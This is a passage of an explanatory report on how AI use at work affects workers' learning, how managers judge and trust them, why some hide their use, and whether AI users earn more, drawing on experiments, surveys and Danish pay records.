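Ratings and other profile details account for only about 3 per cent of the differences in freelancers' ability, so without a proposal to go by, employers mostly compare prices. Able freelancers tend to charge more, so cheaper and weaker applicants win more often. Employers get worse work but pay less for it, so they come out about even, and freelancers bear the loss.

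These percentages come from a simulation, not from counts of who was hired. The simulation also doesn't let employers seek new evidence, such as a paid trial task or a live interview, as many surely would. It covers employers hiring strangers for a few days, whereas the analyst's manager has seen her settle claims for years and doesn't need the Friday report to judge her ability.

The loss would hurt her if she applied to another insurer, and it would also hurt a new graduate with no record. It weakens the claim that managers can reward results without caring how people got them. A manager who pays for results usually hopes for similar results next year, and a polished report is now a poor guide to which analyst can cope when the model gets something wrong.

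### What programmers learned with and without AI

Whether an analyst can cope depends partly on what she learned while using the model. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this on 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. Both researchers have ties to Anthropic, which presumably would have preferred a more favorable result.

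The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks and were told to work as fast as they could. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding bugs in it.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, which is 15 per cent of the total. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17 per cent, and Anthropic summarises the averages as 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, since some people spent as much as 11 minutes writing prompts. But everyone in that group finished both tasks, while four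 of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
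| Asked only about the ideas and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked only about ideas learned about as much as those without AI. The last row is the most interesting for someone who wants to keep the speed, because the two people in it also let the AI write the code. They differed from the people in the first row mainly in asking about the code afterwards, which took them four and a half minutes longer.

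But two people are too few to base a rule on, and the study did not assign these habits at random. Programmers who ask good questions about a new package may be better at learning, with or without AI. The random comparison supports only the broader finding that giving people an assistant and telling them to hurry reduced how much they learned on average.

The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap lasts. Someone who uses Trio every day for a month might catch up. But Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents leave people with even less to think about.

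An employer who wants new staff to learn without AI may find it hard to stop them using it. In the first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings in the second pilot reduced that only to about 25 per cent.

### Whether experienced workers lose skills

In that trial, the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years. That is evidence that experienced people learn less when AI does the work, but not that they lose what they already know.

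Two of the earlier experiments that Shen and Tamkin discuss come closer. Wu and colleagues found that people wrote better performance reviews and welcome emails with AI, but did no better on the next task without it. Wiles and colleagues gave consultants with no technical training an AI tool for data science, and compared it to an "exoskeleton" because the consultants lost the extra ability when they no longer had the tool. In both cases people didn't keep the gains they had made with AI, but the consultants couldn't have lost data science skills because they had none to begin with.

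Surveys suggest that using AI erodes skill, but they can't establish it. Gerlich found in 2025 that knowledge workers who often use AI tend to score worse on critical thinking, and in a survey by Lee and colleagues people reported putting in less mental effort when they used it. But people who dislike effort may also use AI more. None of these studies measured experienced workers' skill without AI before and after a year or two of heavy use, which would be a convincing test.

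It is still reasonable to expect some loss, since most skills fade without practice. If the analyst hasn't written a report by hand for two years, she can probably still write one. But she may lose the knowledge she picked up while adding up the figures, such as what a normal week looks like for each repair shop. That knowledge would have helped her notice an odd number in the model's draft.

### Trusting the model over oneself

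In August 2026 Charter, a research and media company that covers work, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI. It found that 32.8 per cent of executives and 34.8 per cent of managers said they trust AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3 per cent of employees who don't manage anyone (Peck, 2026, *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*). Executives were also more than twice as likely as other workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague (Batchelder, 2026, *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*).

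Trusting the model more than oneself is sometimes reasonable. A manager with no legal training, for example, should probably trust a good model's reading of a contract over their own guess. Brian Elliott, who co-led the survey, thinks the gap between executives and their staff exists partly because executives mostly need summaries, which AI does well, while staff deal with the specifics, where its mistakes show. Peck notes that the survey measures what people say about their trust, not whether they act on it.

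In the survey, more executives than workers say they always or usually check AI output for errors, 81 against 71 per cent. Yet executives are also 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubt. These figures also rest on what people report. Elliott says executives do this because they are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. He gives the example of a finance chief who puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and then quizzes her on the answer.

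This matters for the analyst because people at that level decide how many analysts to employ. A manager who pastes the week's claims into a chatbot and gets a fluent report may not know enough about the repair shops to spot its mistakes. The manager could then wrongly conclude that the model can do the analyst's job. However well she checks her own drafts, that won't affect the decision unless she can point to mistakes that she caught and the model missed.

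### Which habits leave a worker able to catch errors

What the analyst adds by checking a draft depends on how often the model is wrong and how many of its mistakes she finds. Suppose that one draft in ten contains an error that would cost the insurer $2,000, and that half an hour of her time costs about $15. If she catches eight errors in ten, her checking is worth

$$0.10 \times 0.8 \times \$2{,}000 = \$160$$

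per report, more than ten times what it costs. If she skims the draft and catches one in ten, it is worth $20, and her manager might reasonably wonder whether to bother.

The analyst can probably stay nearer to eight than to one with habits such as working out roughly what the total should be before she reads the draft, asking the model why a figure changed, and tracing a surprising number back to the invoices herself. Programmers who did well on the quiz had similar habits. Asking the model to check its own work until it stops finding problems resembles the habit that had the worst results and was also the slowest. If she adds a note asking the reader to verify everything, she passes the job on to a colleague, who may conclude that she isn't needed.

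Neither she nor her manager can easily tell from finished reports whether she could still catch an error. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes a test that an employer could copy. Novice programmers spent 90 minutes building a course enrolment app. The experimenter then switched off their AI without warning, put a fault into working code, and gave them 30 minutes to find and fix it. The insurer could slip a wrong total into one draft a month and see which analysts notice.

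Even a careful analyst can't rely on checking for ever. If better models cut the error rate to one draft in a hundred, the same checking is worth $16 a report, barely more than it costs. After a long run of correct drafts, she is also unlikely to read the next one as closely. Charter's researchers interviewed another 91 workers and found that those who got better at using AI also saw more clearly how much of the work could be done without them. Checking will stay worth paying for longest where a single missed error is very expensive, so an analyst who can spot mistakes in a $500,000 liability claim is safer than one who can spot them in the Friday report.

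## How managers judge workers they know to be using AI

Careful checking helps the analyst's career only if her manager gives her credit for it. A manager who learns that an LLM drafted the Friday report might admire her for saving an afternoon or conclude that she did very little. To find out which reaction is more common, researchers show people the same piece of work and tell only some of them that the worker used AI, so the quality of the work can't explain any difference in how the two groups judge the worker. Most of these experiments find an AI penalty, meaning that people give less pay, credit or trust to a worker they know has used AI than to one who did the same work without it.

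### Lower pay for the same work

*The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies in which 4,956 participants decided how much to pay workers who had or hadn't used AI. They consistently paid the AI users less, across different tasks, employment statuses and forms of pay, and whatever they thought of the quality of the output. Some of the decisions were hypothetical, but the penalty also appeared when participants set real payments for gig workers.

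Kim and colleagues found that participants penalized AI users because they thought these users had put in less effort and had less agency, meaning that less of the main idea or creative contribution came from them.

Freelance work illustrates the effort explanation. Suppose a small insurer pays a freelance analyst $120 for a report, based on four hours of work at about $30 an hour, and later learns that she wrote it in half an hour with an LLM. A client who thinks of pay as a reward for effort will feel that $15 would have been fair, while one who thinks of it as the price of a report will still be willing to pay $120, because the report is just as useful.

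Participants in the experiments paid AI users less because they thought those users had contributed less. The freelancer's price might also fall because others can now write the report in half an hour and may undercut her, but the experiments didn't measure this, since participants weren't comparing offers from rival workers.

Agency matters more to someone deciding how to use AI, because she can change it. Workers who kept control of the core creative part of the task recovered most of the lost pay. An analyst, for example, might decide for herself what the week's figures mean and what her manager should do about them, and leave only the wording to the LLM. Christoph Riedl, who worked on the studies, also advises workers to spell out exactly what they did, according to The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*. The article describes a worker who thinks his promotion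 stalled because his managers came to assume that AI had done all his good work.

*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports that participants spent their own money to reduce the earnings of peers who had used an LLM for a task. The participants were judging peers, though, and a manager has less reason than a rival to resent someone for finishing early.

### Less trust in the worker

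Meyers, Briker and Bigman (2026) ran six studies of trust, published in The Leadership Quarterly. Five were games played for real money, according to Blizovsky's (2026) Hebrew report for the science site Hayadan. Participants decided whether to trust another person, and their earnings depended on the decision. In one game, supervisors trusted an employee 68 per cent of the time when the employee had worked without AI. Tangermann reports that the figure was 24 per cent when the employee had used AI.

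The supervisors knew whether the employee had used AI but did not base their decision on the quality of the report, so the 44-point drop measures what people expect of AI-assisted work before they see it. Some distrust is reasonable in that position. People do accept a model's wrong answers, as many of the BCG consultants did, and a supervisor who can't inspect a report can't tell whether anyone checked it. The analyst's manager, however, can read the report and compare it with last week's.

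The sixth study was closer to a real review, because academic supervisors assessed real work by graduate students. Blizovsky describes the finding as consistent across the studies.

In a spring 2026 experiment, Atlassian, which sells software for workplace teams, showed 961 US office workers the same email summarising a business proposal, with a note on how a hypothetical colleague had written it. Some notes mentioned AI, with varying detail and reasons, and others didn't. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-visibility project if the note mentioned AI. Based on Atlassian's other figures, this looks like a fall from roughly 70 per cent to somewhere in the forties.

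Atlassian also says that participants rated the AI user "10x lazier" than a colleague who didn't mention AI. A ratio like this can be large because very few people call the other colleague lazy. If 2 per cent of participants thought that colleague was lazy and 20 per cent thought the AI user was, the ratio would be ten, but four out of five participants would still not think the AI user was lazy.

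Jessica Reif, a doctoral student at Duke University, and her colleagues Larrick and Soll ran four experiments on more than 4,400 people, according to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*. They found that people expect others to think less of them for using AI, and that others do. One experiment compared employees who got help from AI with employees who got other help or none, to separate a dislike of AI from a dislike of people who need help. Reif (2024) attributes the reaction to uncertainty about who deserves the credit. In her account, AI reduces the effort and ability that a good result requires, so observers infer that the person using it is less hardworking and less able.

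In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted workers less when the workers admitted using AI (*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, University of Arizona, 2025). None of the several wordings they tried for the admission removed this loss of trust. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke attributes the loss to doubts about legitimacy, meaning whether using AI is a proper way to do the work. If so, an employer should be able to reduce the loss by making clear that AI use is proper.

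Workers whose own AI use has been judged are no more lenient when they judge others. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI in a paid job because they expected a human resources manager to mark them down for it. Some of them later ranked 20 other workers using profiles that showed each person's accuracy and AI use in the first job. They earned more if their ranking matched how many answers those people got right in a second job, but they still marked down people who had relied on AI.

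That may have been sensible. If two workers were equally accurate in the first job and one relied on AI more, the other probably knew more. A manager who wants to know what the analyst could do without AI can reasonably consider her use of it. Paying her less for a report that has already turned out to be good is harder to justify.

### What makes the penalty smaller

Permission to use AI doesn't seem to prevent a loss of trust. Blizovsky reports that supervisors in the trust studies trusted AI users less even where the organisation allowed AI, and that the loss shrank and was no longer statistically significant only where the organisation explicitly encouraged it. Tangermann writes that the loss persisted even in workplaces that encourage AI. Blizovsky's account is probably the better guide because it is more specific and includes a chart from Bigman. Both accounts could be true, because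 a loss can exist but be too small for a study to distinguish from zero.

In workplaces that celebrate AI, the laziness penalty almost disappears, and Atlassian's participants rated AI users as more efficient than colleagues who didn't mention AI. But Atlassian asked participants to describe their own team's norms rather than choosing which teams would celebrate AI, and such teams are concentrated in technology companies and in jobs that have used AI longest. People who choose to work there may already have thought well of AI users, so an insurer that put up posters celebrating AI would probably not get the same result.

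How managers judge workers who use AI also seems to depend on how much they use it themselves. In Reif, Larrick and Soll's hiring experiment, managers who didn't use AI were less likely to pick candidates who did, while managers who used it often tended to prefer them. Human resources specialists quoted by WorldatWork, an association for pay and benefits professionals, also think leaders who rarely use AI are prone to react badly when staff disclose using it. Gallup's figures suggest that only about a third of managers use AI at least a few times a week, so the analyst probably reports to one who uses it less often than that.

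The task also matters. Reif and her colleagues found that observers minded AI use less when AI was clearly useful for it. The analyst's manager may be happy for an LLM to add up 300 invoices but appalled to learn that it wrote to a customer whose house had burned down.

The reason a worker gives for using AI makes a small difference to how she is judged. In Atlassian's experiment, 43 per cent of participants recommended a colleague who said she had used AI to save time, against 51 per cent for one who said she had used it to support the team and the client. The two colleagues' ratings for effort were 45 and 56 per cent. Both still did much worse than the colleague who did not mention AI.

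A contract protects workers more directly. Kim and colleagues found a smaller penalty where the employment contract didn't allow pay cuts. The analyst has a salary, so her manager probably can't pay her less for a report that took half an hour, though a freelancer has no such protection. But managers usually have more discretion over raises, bonuses and promotions than over salaries, so the analyst could still lose out on those.

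### AI skills on a CV

Employers react differently to AI skills on a job application. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in the United Kingdom and the United States, in August and September 2025. They showed each person 10 to 15 pairs of invented CVs for an office assistant, a graphic designer or a software engineer, and asked which candidate they would invite to an interview. AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an invitation by about 8 to 15 percentage points.

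Recruiters had to pick one CV from each pair, so a candidate with no advantage would win half the time. Among otherwise equal candidates, one with a company certificate in AI won about 62 per cent of the time. This could have happened even if most recruiters didn't care about AI skills. If 24 per cent of them always chose the candidate with the certificate and the rest chose at random, that candidate would win 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 62 per cent of the time. Even a faint preference can also decide the choice when two CVs are nearly the same.

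The advantage is also relative, because one candidate in a pair gains only when the other loses. If every applicant for a job listed AI skills, none would gain. That may happen soon, because anyone can claim the skill and certificates added little to the claim.

| Role | Chance of an invitation with AI skills (50% = no advantage) | Recruiters with a negative view of AI skills |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | about 60–72% | 22.0% |
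| Office assistant | about 55–60% | 24.8% |
| Graphic designer | about 50–62% | 43.8% |

AI skills also helped candidates whom recruiters tend to pass over. Without AI skills, applicants aged about 60 were chosen over applicants aged about 32 only 30 to 38 per cent of the time. With them, older software engineers and office assistants were chosen almost as often as the younger applicants. The largest effect in the experiment was for office assistants without a degree, who gained up to 25 percentage points from a university certificate in AI.

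There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The recruiters weren't really hiring anyone, and Microsoft, which sells AI tools to employers, funded the work. The researchers sometimes gave the rival candidate a certificate in something other than AI, but only when the candidate with the AI qualification was older or less educated. When the candidates were otherwise equal, some of the gain may come from having an extra qualification, whatever its subject.

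Field experiments with real vacancies give mixed results. In *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025) sent 1,185 applications to British employers and added advanced AI qualifications to some of them at random. They found no significant effect on callbacks overall, but did find gains in engineering and marketing. If half the applications listed AI qualifications and about one in five got callbacks, the margin of error would be between four and five percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a small gain but probably not one of 10 points. However, the applications date from 2021, before ChatGPT, when few employers outside technology had any use for AI skills.

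Nick Drydakis of Anglia Ruskin University also sent invented applications to British employers. He found that graduates who had studied AI for business were far more likely to get an interview and received higher wage offers, according to CIO Dive. A team led from the University of Hong Kong registered a similar experiment, *The Demand for Artificial Intelligence Ability*, for February to August 2026, which should provide more recent evidence.

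### Why employers can prize the skill and mark down its use

A recruiter judges what a candidate will be able to do, so AI skills help the candidate, but a manager reviewing a finished report judges how much of it the analyst contributed, and AI use makes that contribution look smaller. The same person can sincerely hold both views, just as a restaurant owner might prefer to hire a cook who knows how to use a food processor and still admire hand-cut vegetables more.

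The CVs also described the skill in a flattering way, presenting office assistants who could automate workflows and reports. This suggests someone who decides what the software should do, so in Kim and colleagues' terms, those candidates had agency. When a manager reads a note that a colleague wrote an email with AI, the manager can't tell whether the colleague contributed anything.

The results for graphic designers fall in between and fit this explanation. Recruiters for design jobs were almost evenly split on AI skills, and designers who merely claimed such skills gained almost nothing. Stephany and colleagues suggest that recruiters doubt the creative ability of candidates who rely on image generators. Clients mainly buy a designer's ideas, so using AI threatens the designer's credit for the most valuable part of the job.

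The apparent conflict comes partly from who is judging. Recruiters who used AI every day or week chose software engineers with AI skills nearly 75 per cent of the time. Those who used it monthly or less chose candidates with AI skills only about 50 to 55 per cent of the time in every role. So the kind of person who values AI skills on a CV also tends to forgive AI use at work, and the analyst's prospects may depend more on which manager she gets than on whether employers in general approve of AI.

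AI use that nobody notices can also help workers. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied a proposal-writing tool that Freelancer.com introduced in 2023. Freelancers who got access to it wrote letters better tailored to the job and were more likely to hear back from employers, and the weakest writers improved most. But across the site, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51 per cent, which fits Galdin and Silbert's finding that employers there came to value tailoring less.

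### From experiments to real reviews

These experiments show that many people think less of workers who use AI, even when the work is the same. The effect on an ordinary performance review is probably smaller than the experiments suggest.

In most of these studies, participants know almost nothing about the worker except whether AI was involved, so that fact strongly affects their judgment. The analyst's manager knows how many claims she settled, how often customers complained and whether she was right about the repair shop that pads its invoices. Learning that she used AI should change the manager's opinion much less than a stranger's, because the manager also has several years of evidence about her work.

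The comparison with unaided work is also becoming unrealistic. Readers of a note that doesn't mention AI seem to assume that the colleague did the work without it, but in Atlassian's own survey, 94 per cent of US knowledge workers had used AI in the past month. Once managers assume that everyone uses it, the penalty for saying so should shrink, because they will learn nothing new from an analyst who does.

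Participants also lose nothing by being unfair. A manager who denies a raise to a productive analyst may lose her to another insurer, and some employers now mark people down in reviews for using too little AI. Neither pressure exists in a one-off experiment. Players in the games run by Meyers and his colleagues did lose out when their distrust was misplaced, and the penalty for using AI was still among the largest found, but they couldn't judge the work first.

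The penalty still deserves attention because it appeared with real payments to gig workers and in assessments of real student work, the settings that most resemble a freelance job and a supervisor's review. It is probably a good guide to how a client will treat a freelancer on a first job, but a poorer one to how a manager will treat an analyst with ten years in the job. Even there, a small bias could matter when a manager has to choose which of two people with similar records to promote.

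### Workers who hide their use

Many workers avoid the penalty by not disclosing their AI use, but the share who do depends heavily on the survey question. *Why your employees are lying about using AI* (Redelinghuys, 2026) quotes a KPMG figure for people who conceal AI use and pass the output off as their own. TechRadar's *Nearly a third of AI users are hiding it from their employers* is about people who hide their use from their employer. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) and Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), which covers a survey of 25,000 people, are about the use of forbidden tools.

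| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Redelinghuys | Employees who hide AI use and present the output as their own | 57% |
| Lichtenberg | US workers who have passed off AI-generated work as their own | 32.5% |
| TechRadar | AI users who hide it from their employer | nearly a third |
| Atlassian | US knowledge workers who are not open about their AI use | about 20–25% |
| Udinmwen | Office workers who secretly use banned AI tools | about two-thirds |
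| Claims Journal | UK workers who have used a tool their employer bans or would disapprove of | almost 10% |

The last two figures are so far apart that the surveys must have asked different questions or reached very different people. Several of the companies behind these numbers also sell something related to the problem, and Redelinghuys, for example, works for a security company. A fifth to a third seems a reasonable estimate of the share of US workers who keep their AI use from their managers in 2026. The share has probably fallen, since it was 48.7 per cent in Lichtenberg's figures a year earlier.

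Fear of seeming lazy is only one reason to hide. In Deloitte's survey, 63 per cent of respondents worried that their manager might think AI can do their job. Paul Lee, who ran the survey, describes workers as thinking that AI could make them more valuable and could "diminish my worth" at the same time. Cawley (2026), in *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses*, connects the habit among younger workers with trying to hold on to their jobs. Others expect higher targets if they admit how much time they save. Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers of the University of Southern California found that people who mistrust their organisation are less open about using AI, according to USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?*

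Some workers hide AI use because it breaks the rules, and they risk being dismissed if they are caught. Claims Journal reports that Gloucestershire Police in England dismissed a member of staff who used personal accounts to get round its block on AI sites. In another British case, an employer told a tribunal that it had dismissed a man for relying on AI-generated writing, but he argues that the real reason was that he had raised concerns about how the company handled data. If the employer's account is right, the case is close to what people who warn against relying on AI predict.

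Whether workers are better off hiding their AI use depends on the chance of discovery. Schilke and Reimann found that people lose more trust when someone else exposes their AI use than when they admit it. Suppose that the analyst would lose 10 points of her manager's trust by admitting it and 25 by being caught. She would then keep more trust on average by hiding it, as long as the chance of being caught is below 10/25, or 40 per cent. If she uses ChatGPT on her own phone, the chance may be small. An employment lawyer told Bloomberg, in an article republished by Claims Journal, that employers don't necessarily have evidence in such cases. If the insurer supplies the chatbot and can read her prompts, she would do better to tell her manager herself.

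Hiding AI use also makes the manager's judgments less accurate. Suppose again that 60 of an office's 100 analysts use AI and 45 of those 60 don't disclose it. The manager hears from 15 users and assumes that the other 85 analysts work unaided, but 45 of those 85, or 53 per cent, use AI. If the manager marks down everyone known to use AI, only the 15 who disclosed it will get lower ratings.

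## Whether workers who use AI are paid more

In surveys, workers who use AI earn a lot more than those who don't, even if managers think less of workers who admit to using it. Northern Kentucky University's *How Artificial Intelligence Use in Education and the Workplace Impacts Performance* reports that frequent users earn an average of $67,525 a year, 28 per cent more than the $52,681 earned by people who rarely or never use it. Nexford University found a gap of 40 per cent, with daily users earning $81,731 and non-users $58,206. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey by the company Software Finder, workers who embrace AI earned $81,526 and those who resist it $65,645.

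HRD's *AI is quietly redrawing career paths* presents the Northern Kentucky gap as a career advantage, with AI users "getting promoted faster". The university's own account has no figures on promotions. It also counts anyone who uses AI a few times a month as a frequent user and describes the results as exploratory.

### How selection can produce a pay gap

These surveys compare everyone who uses AI with everyone who doesn't, so they can end up comparing a finance director who asks ChatGPT for summaries with a warehouse worker. Makridis found in Gallup's data that AI use rises steeply with pay, and that alone can produce a large pay gap between the two groups.

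Suppose an insurer has 100 junior staff earning $40,000 and 100 senior staff earning $85,000, and AI has no effect on anyone's pay. If 20 of the juniors and 50 of the seniors use it, the average user earns about $72,100 and the average non-user about $57,300. The gap is $14,800, almost exactly the same as in the Northern Kentucky survey.

Raises in the same survey are a better clue to how AI affects pay. Among frequent users, 36 per cent reported receiving one, against 32 per cent of the others. Even if a typical raise were 10 per cent, four more raises per hundred people would increase the group's average pay by only about $200. The survey included only 700 employed people, so a four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

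Economists have faced a similar question about computers. In 1993 Alan Krueger found that US workers who used computers earned considerably more than similar workers who didn't, and many people concluded that computer skills raised pay. Four years later John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found a similar premium for German workers who used pencils at work. Employers were unlikely to be paying extra for pencil skills, so the more likely explanation was that better-paid people tended to have jobs that required pencils and computers.

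### Premiums in job adverts

Job adverts suggest an even larger reward. The accounting firm PwC found that employers pay 62 per cent more for roles in which they ask for AI skills by name, as Smith (2026) reports. But only 3.2 per cent of Danish adverts mentioned such skills in 2025, up from 2.1 per cent a year earlier, according to PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026). Some of those roles are probably for specialists who build AI systems, and their salaries are a poor guide to what the claims analyst could earn by using a chatbot well.

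The premium is much smaller among people who do the same job. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, used Revelio, a database built from online CVs and professional profiles, to compare people who started in the same occupation, firm, city and year. Starting pay was 8 to 9 per cent higher for those who listed generative AI skills.

Even this figure may not measure how much AI skills raise pay. Revelio estimates most starting salaries from details such as firm, job title and seniority, so part of the premium may exist because people with AI skills start in jobs with better titles. Azar and colleagues don't treat the premium as the return to learning AI, since ambitious people may be more likely to list the skill.

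Employers are less generous to workers they already employ. In a Payscale survey, 55 per cent of employers offered nothing extra for AI skills, while only 14 per cent offered higher base pay, 10 per cent bonuses and 9 per cent other long-term incentives, according to CBS News' *AI skills are in demand, but don't always command a pay premium*.

### What Danish pay records show

The best way to separate AI's effect from selection is to know what the users earned before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, to link their survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation. The records start before ChatGPT's release and run to December 2024. Just over a fifth of the workers invited took part in the survey.

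Denmark is a good place to look for an effect. Danes took up chatbots about as fast as Americans did, firms can hire and fire cheaply, and most workers in these occupations negotiate their pay every year.

After allowing for occupation, age, sex and experience, chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9 per cent more than people who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, and other users earned about 4 per cent more. These gaps are not evidence of an AI premium, because they already existed in full in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and had not grown two years later.

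| Source | Who is ahead | Gap | What the comparison allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexford University | Daily AI users | 40% | Nothing |
| Northern Kentucky University | Frequent AI users | 28% | Nothing |
| Lichtenberg | Workers who embrace AI | 24% | Nothing |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Users whose employers encourage AI | 9% | Occupation, age, sex, experience |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Other users | 4% | Occupation, age, sex, experience |
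| Humlum and Vestergaard | Nobody | about 0% | The same, and each person's earlier pay |

The margin of error in the last row rules out an average effect above 2 per cent in either direction, or $1,200 a year for someone earning $60,000. Users' pay was already rising a little faster than other workers' before ChatGPT, and if the economists don't subtract that trend, they can rule out only effects above 3 per cent.

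Most users may have barely used the chatbots, which could hide gains among heavier users. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore looked separately at people who used chatbots daily, people who had started by 2023, people who reported saving more than an hour a day, and people whose employers encouraged use and provided both a chatbot and training. They found no pay gains in any of these groups or in any of the 11 occupations, though the margins of error are wider for each occupation.

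Selection could still hide a gain if the workers who took up chatbots were about to fall behind for some other reason. To check this, the economists reran the test using only the differences in use that came from employers' policies, which workers rarely decide. They again found no effect. When asked whether chatbots had affected their earnings, 97.7 per cent of users and 99.5 per cent of non-users said no.

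### How much the null result rules out

The study is strong evidence that using a chatbot didn't bring large raises by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence that employers keep the gains, because there may have been little to share. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated an average time saving of 3 per cent in an earlier version of the paper. If employers had passed on half of that, pay would have risen by 1.5 per cent, an increase too small for the later version's estimates to distinguish from zero.

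The result for people who save more than an hour a day is more informative, since an hour is an eighth of an eight-hour day. But the economists describe this in their summary as an hour "per day of usage", so someone who uses a chatbot only on Fridays might save just an hour a week.

A comparison of users with non-users would also miss any change that affected both groups equally. If chatbots had lowered every accountant's pay by 5 per cent, the estimated effect would be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such a change and didn't find one. The 11 occupations' share of all Danish earnings and hours stayed at a fifth, and almost no non-users thought that chatbots had changed their pay.

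The survey also included only people who had a job in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so the comparison leaves out anyone who had used chatbots, lost their job in 2023 and left the occupation.

### Users who changed occupation

Chatbot users did move between occupations more often than non-users. By December 2024, their hours in their latest occupation exceeded those of non-users by 4 per cent of a full-time job, relative to late 2022. That is equivalent to roughly four extra movers for every 100 users. Most of the extra moves were into IT support and, to a lesser extent, clerical work. There was no such pattern among teachers or accountants, who need years of formal education that a chatbot can't replace.

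The earnings of AI users who switched occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Their new occupations generally paid more, which accounts for about 3 of the 12 points.

The 12-point figure doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard compared switchers with everyone else in work, most of whom stayed in the same occupation. People often change occupation because the new job pays more, whether or not they use a chatbot. Isolating that effect would require comparing AI users who switched with non-users who switched.

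Changing jobs could also lead people to use chatbots. Someone who has just started in IT support, for example, has a lot to look up. Users and non-users had changed jobs at similar rates before ChatGPT, which makes it less likely that users were just people who change jobs more often. But the survey didn't record when each person started using a chatbot, so it can't show whether the chatbot or the new job came first.

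Even if chatbots caused every extra move, four people in 100 gaining 12 per cent would raise the average user's pay by about 0.5 per cent. That gain would be too small to detect in the study's main result.

### What pay data from 2024 can't show about agents

In late 2024 most people used chatbots to draft a text or answer a question, then carried on with the work themselves. Agents came into wide use later. The pay of people who saved 3 per cent of their time is a poor guide to the pay of an analyst who hands a quarter of her job to an agent.

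Pay also responds slowly. Someone who negotiates once a year had perhaps two chances to ask for a raise between ChatGPT's release and the end of the data, and at the first, many managers had barely heard of it. People who took up chatbots early had the most time to get a raise and still saw no gain in pay, which suggests that delay isn't the whole explanation.

Repeating the study with 2026 data would be valuable but harder. By 2024, 93 per cent of staff in the Danish workplaces that gave the most support had already tried a chatbot. Once nearly everyone uses AI, there will be few non-users to compare them with, and those few will be unusual people in unusual jobs. Economists will have to compare heavy users with light ones, or early users with late ones.

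### Pay in exposed occupations

Newer studies cover 2025 and part of 2026, but they compare occupations instead of people. In July 2026 the investment firm Apollo published *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, by its chief economist, Torsten Slok, and a colleague (Edlich and Slok, 2026). The paper measured exposure with the Anthropic Economic Index, which records the share of an occupation's tasks that people have been seen doing with Claude. It compared occupations that score at least 0.5 with the rest, before and after 2023, and found that real pay in the first group fell behind by 6.7 per cent. It found no detectable change in employment.

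Lichtenberg and other journalists reported this as evidence that AI is shrinking paychecks. The result is fragile, though. Of the 321 occupations, only 11 score 0.5 or more, and the effect depends heavily on where the line falls:

| Lowest score that counts as high exposure | Estimated effect on real pay |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.9% |
| 0.5 | −6.7% |
| 0.6 | −1.7%, not statistically significant |

Edlich and Slok's main estimate is more than three times as large as either of the other two, although they write that it lies between them. If AI were holding pay down, the effect should be largest in occupations scoring above 0.6. But when the cutoff is raised from 0.5 to 0.6, most of the effect disappears, even though only four occupations leave the exposed group (statistical assistants, software testers, financial analysts and database architects).

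The paper's appendix shows that pay changes varied among the 11 occupations. Real pay fell by 6.1 per cent for computer programmers, who have the highest score, but rose by 2 to 3 per cent in each of the next four occupations, which include customer service and data entry. Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are probably capturing the gains from AI by holding down wages, but this is a guess, because they have no data on those firms' output or profits.

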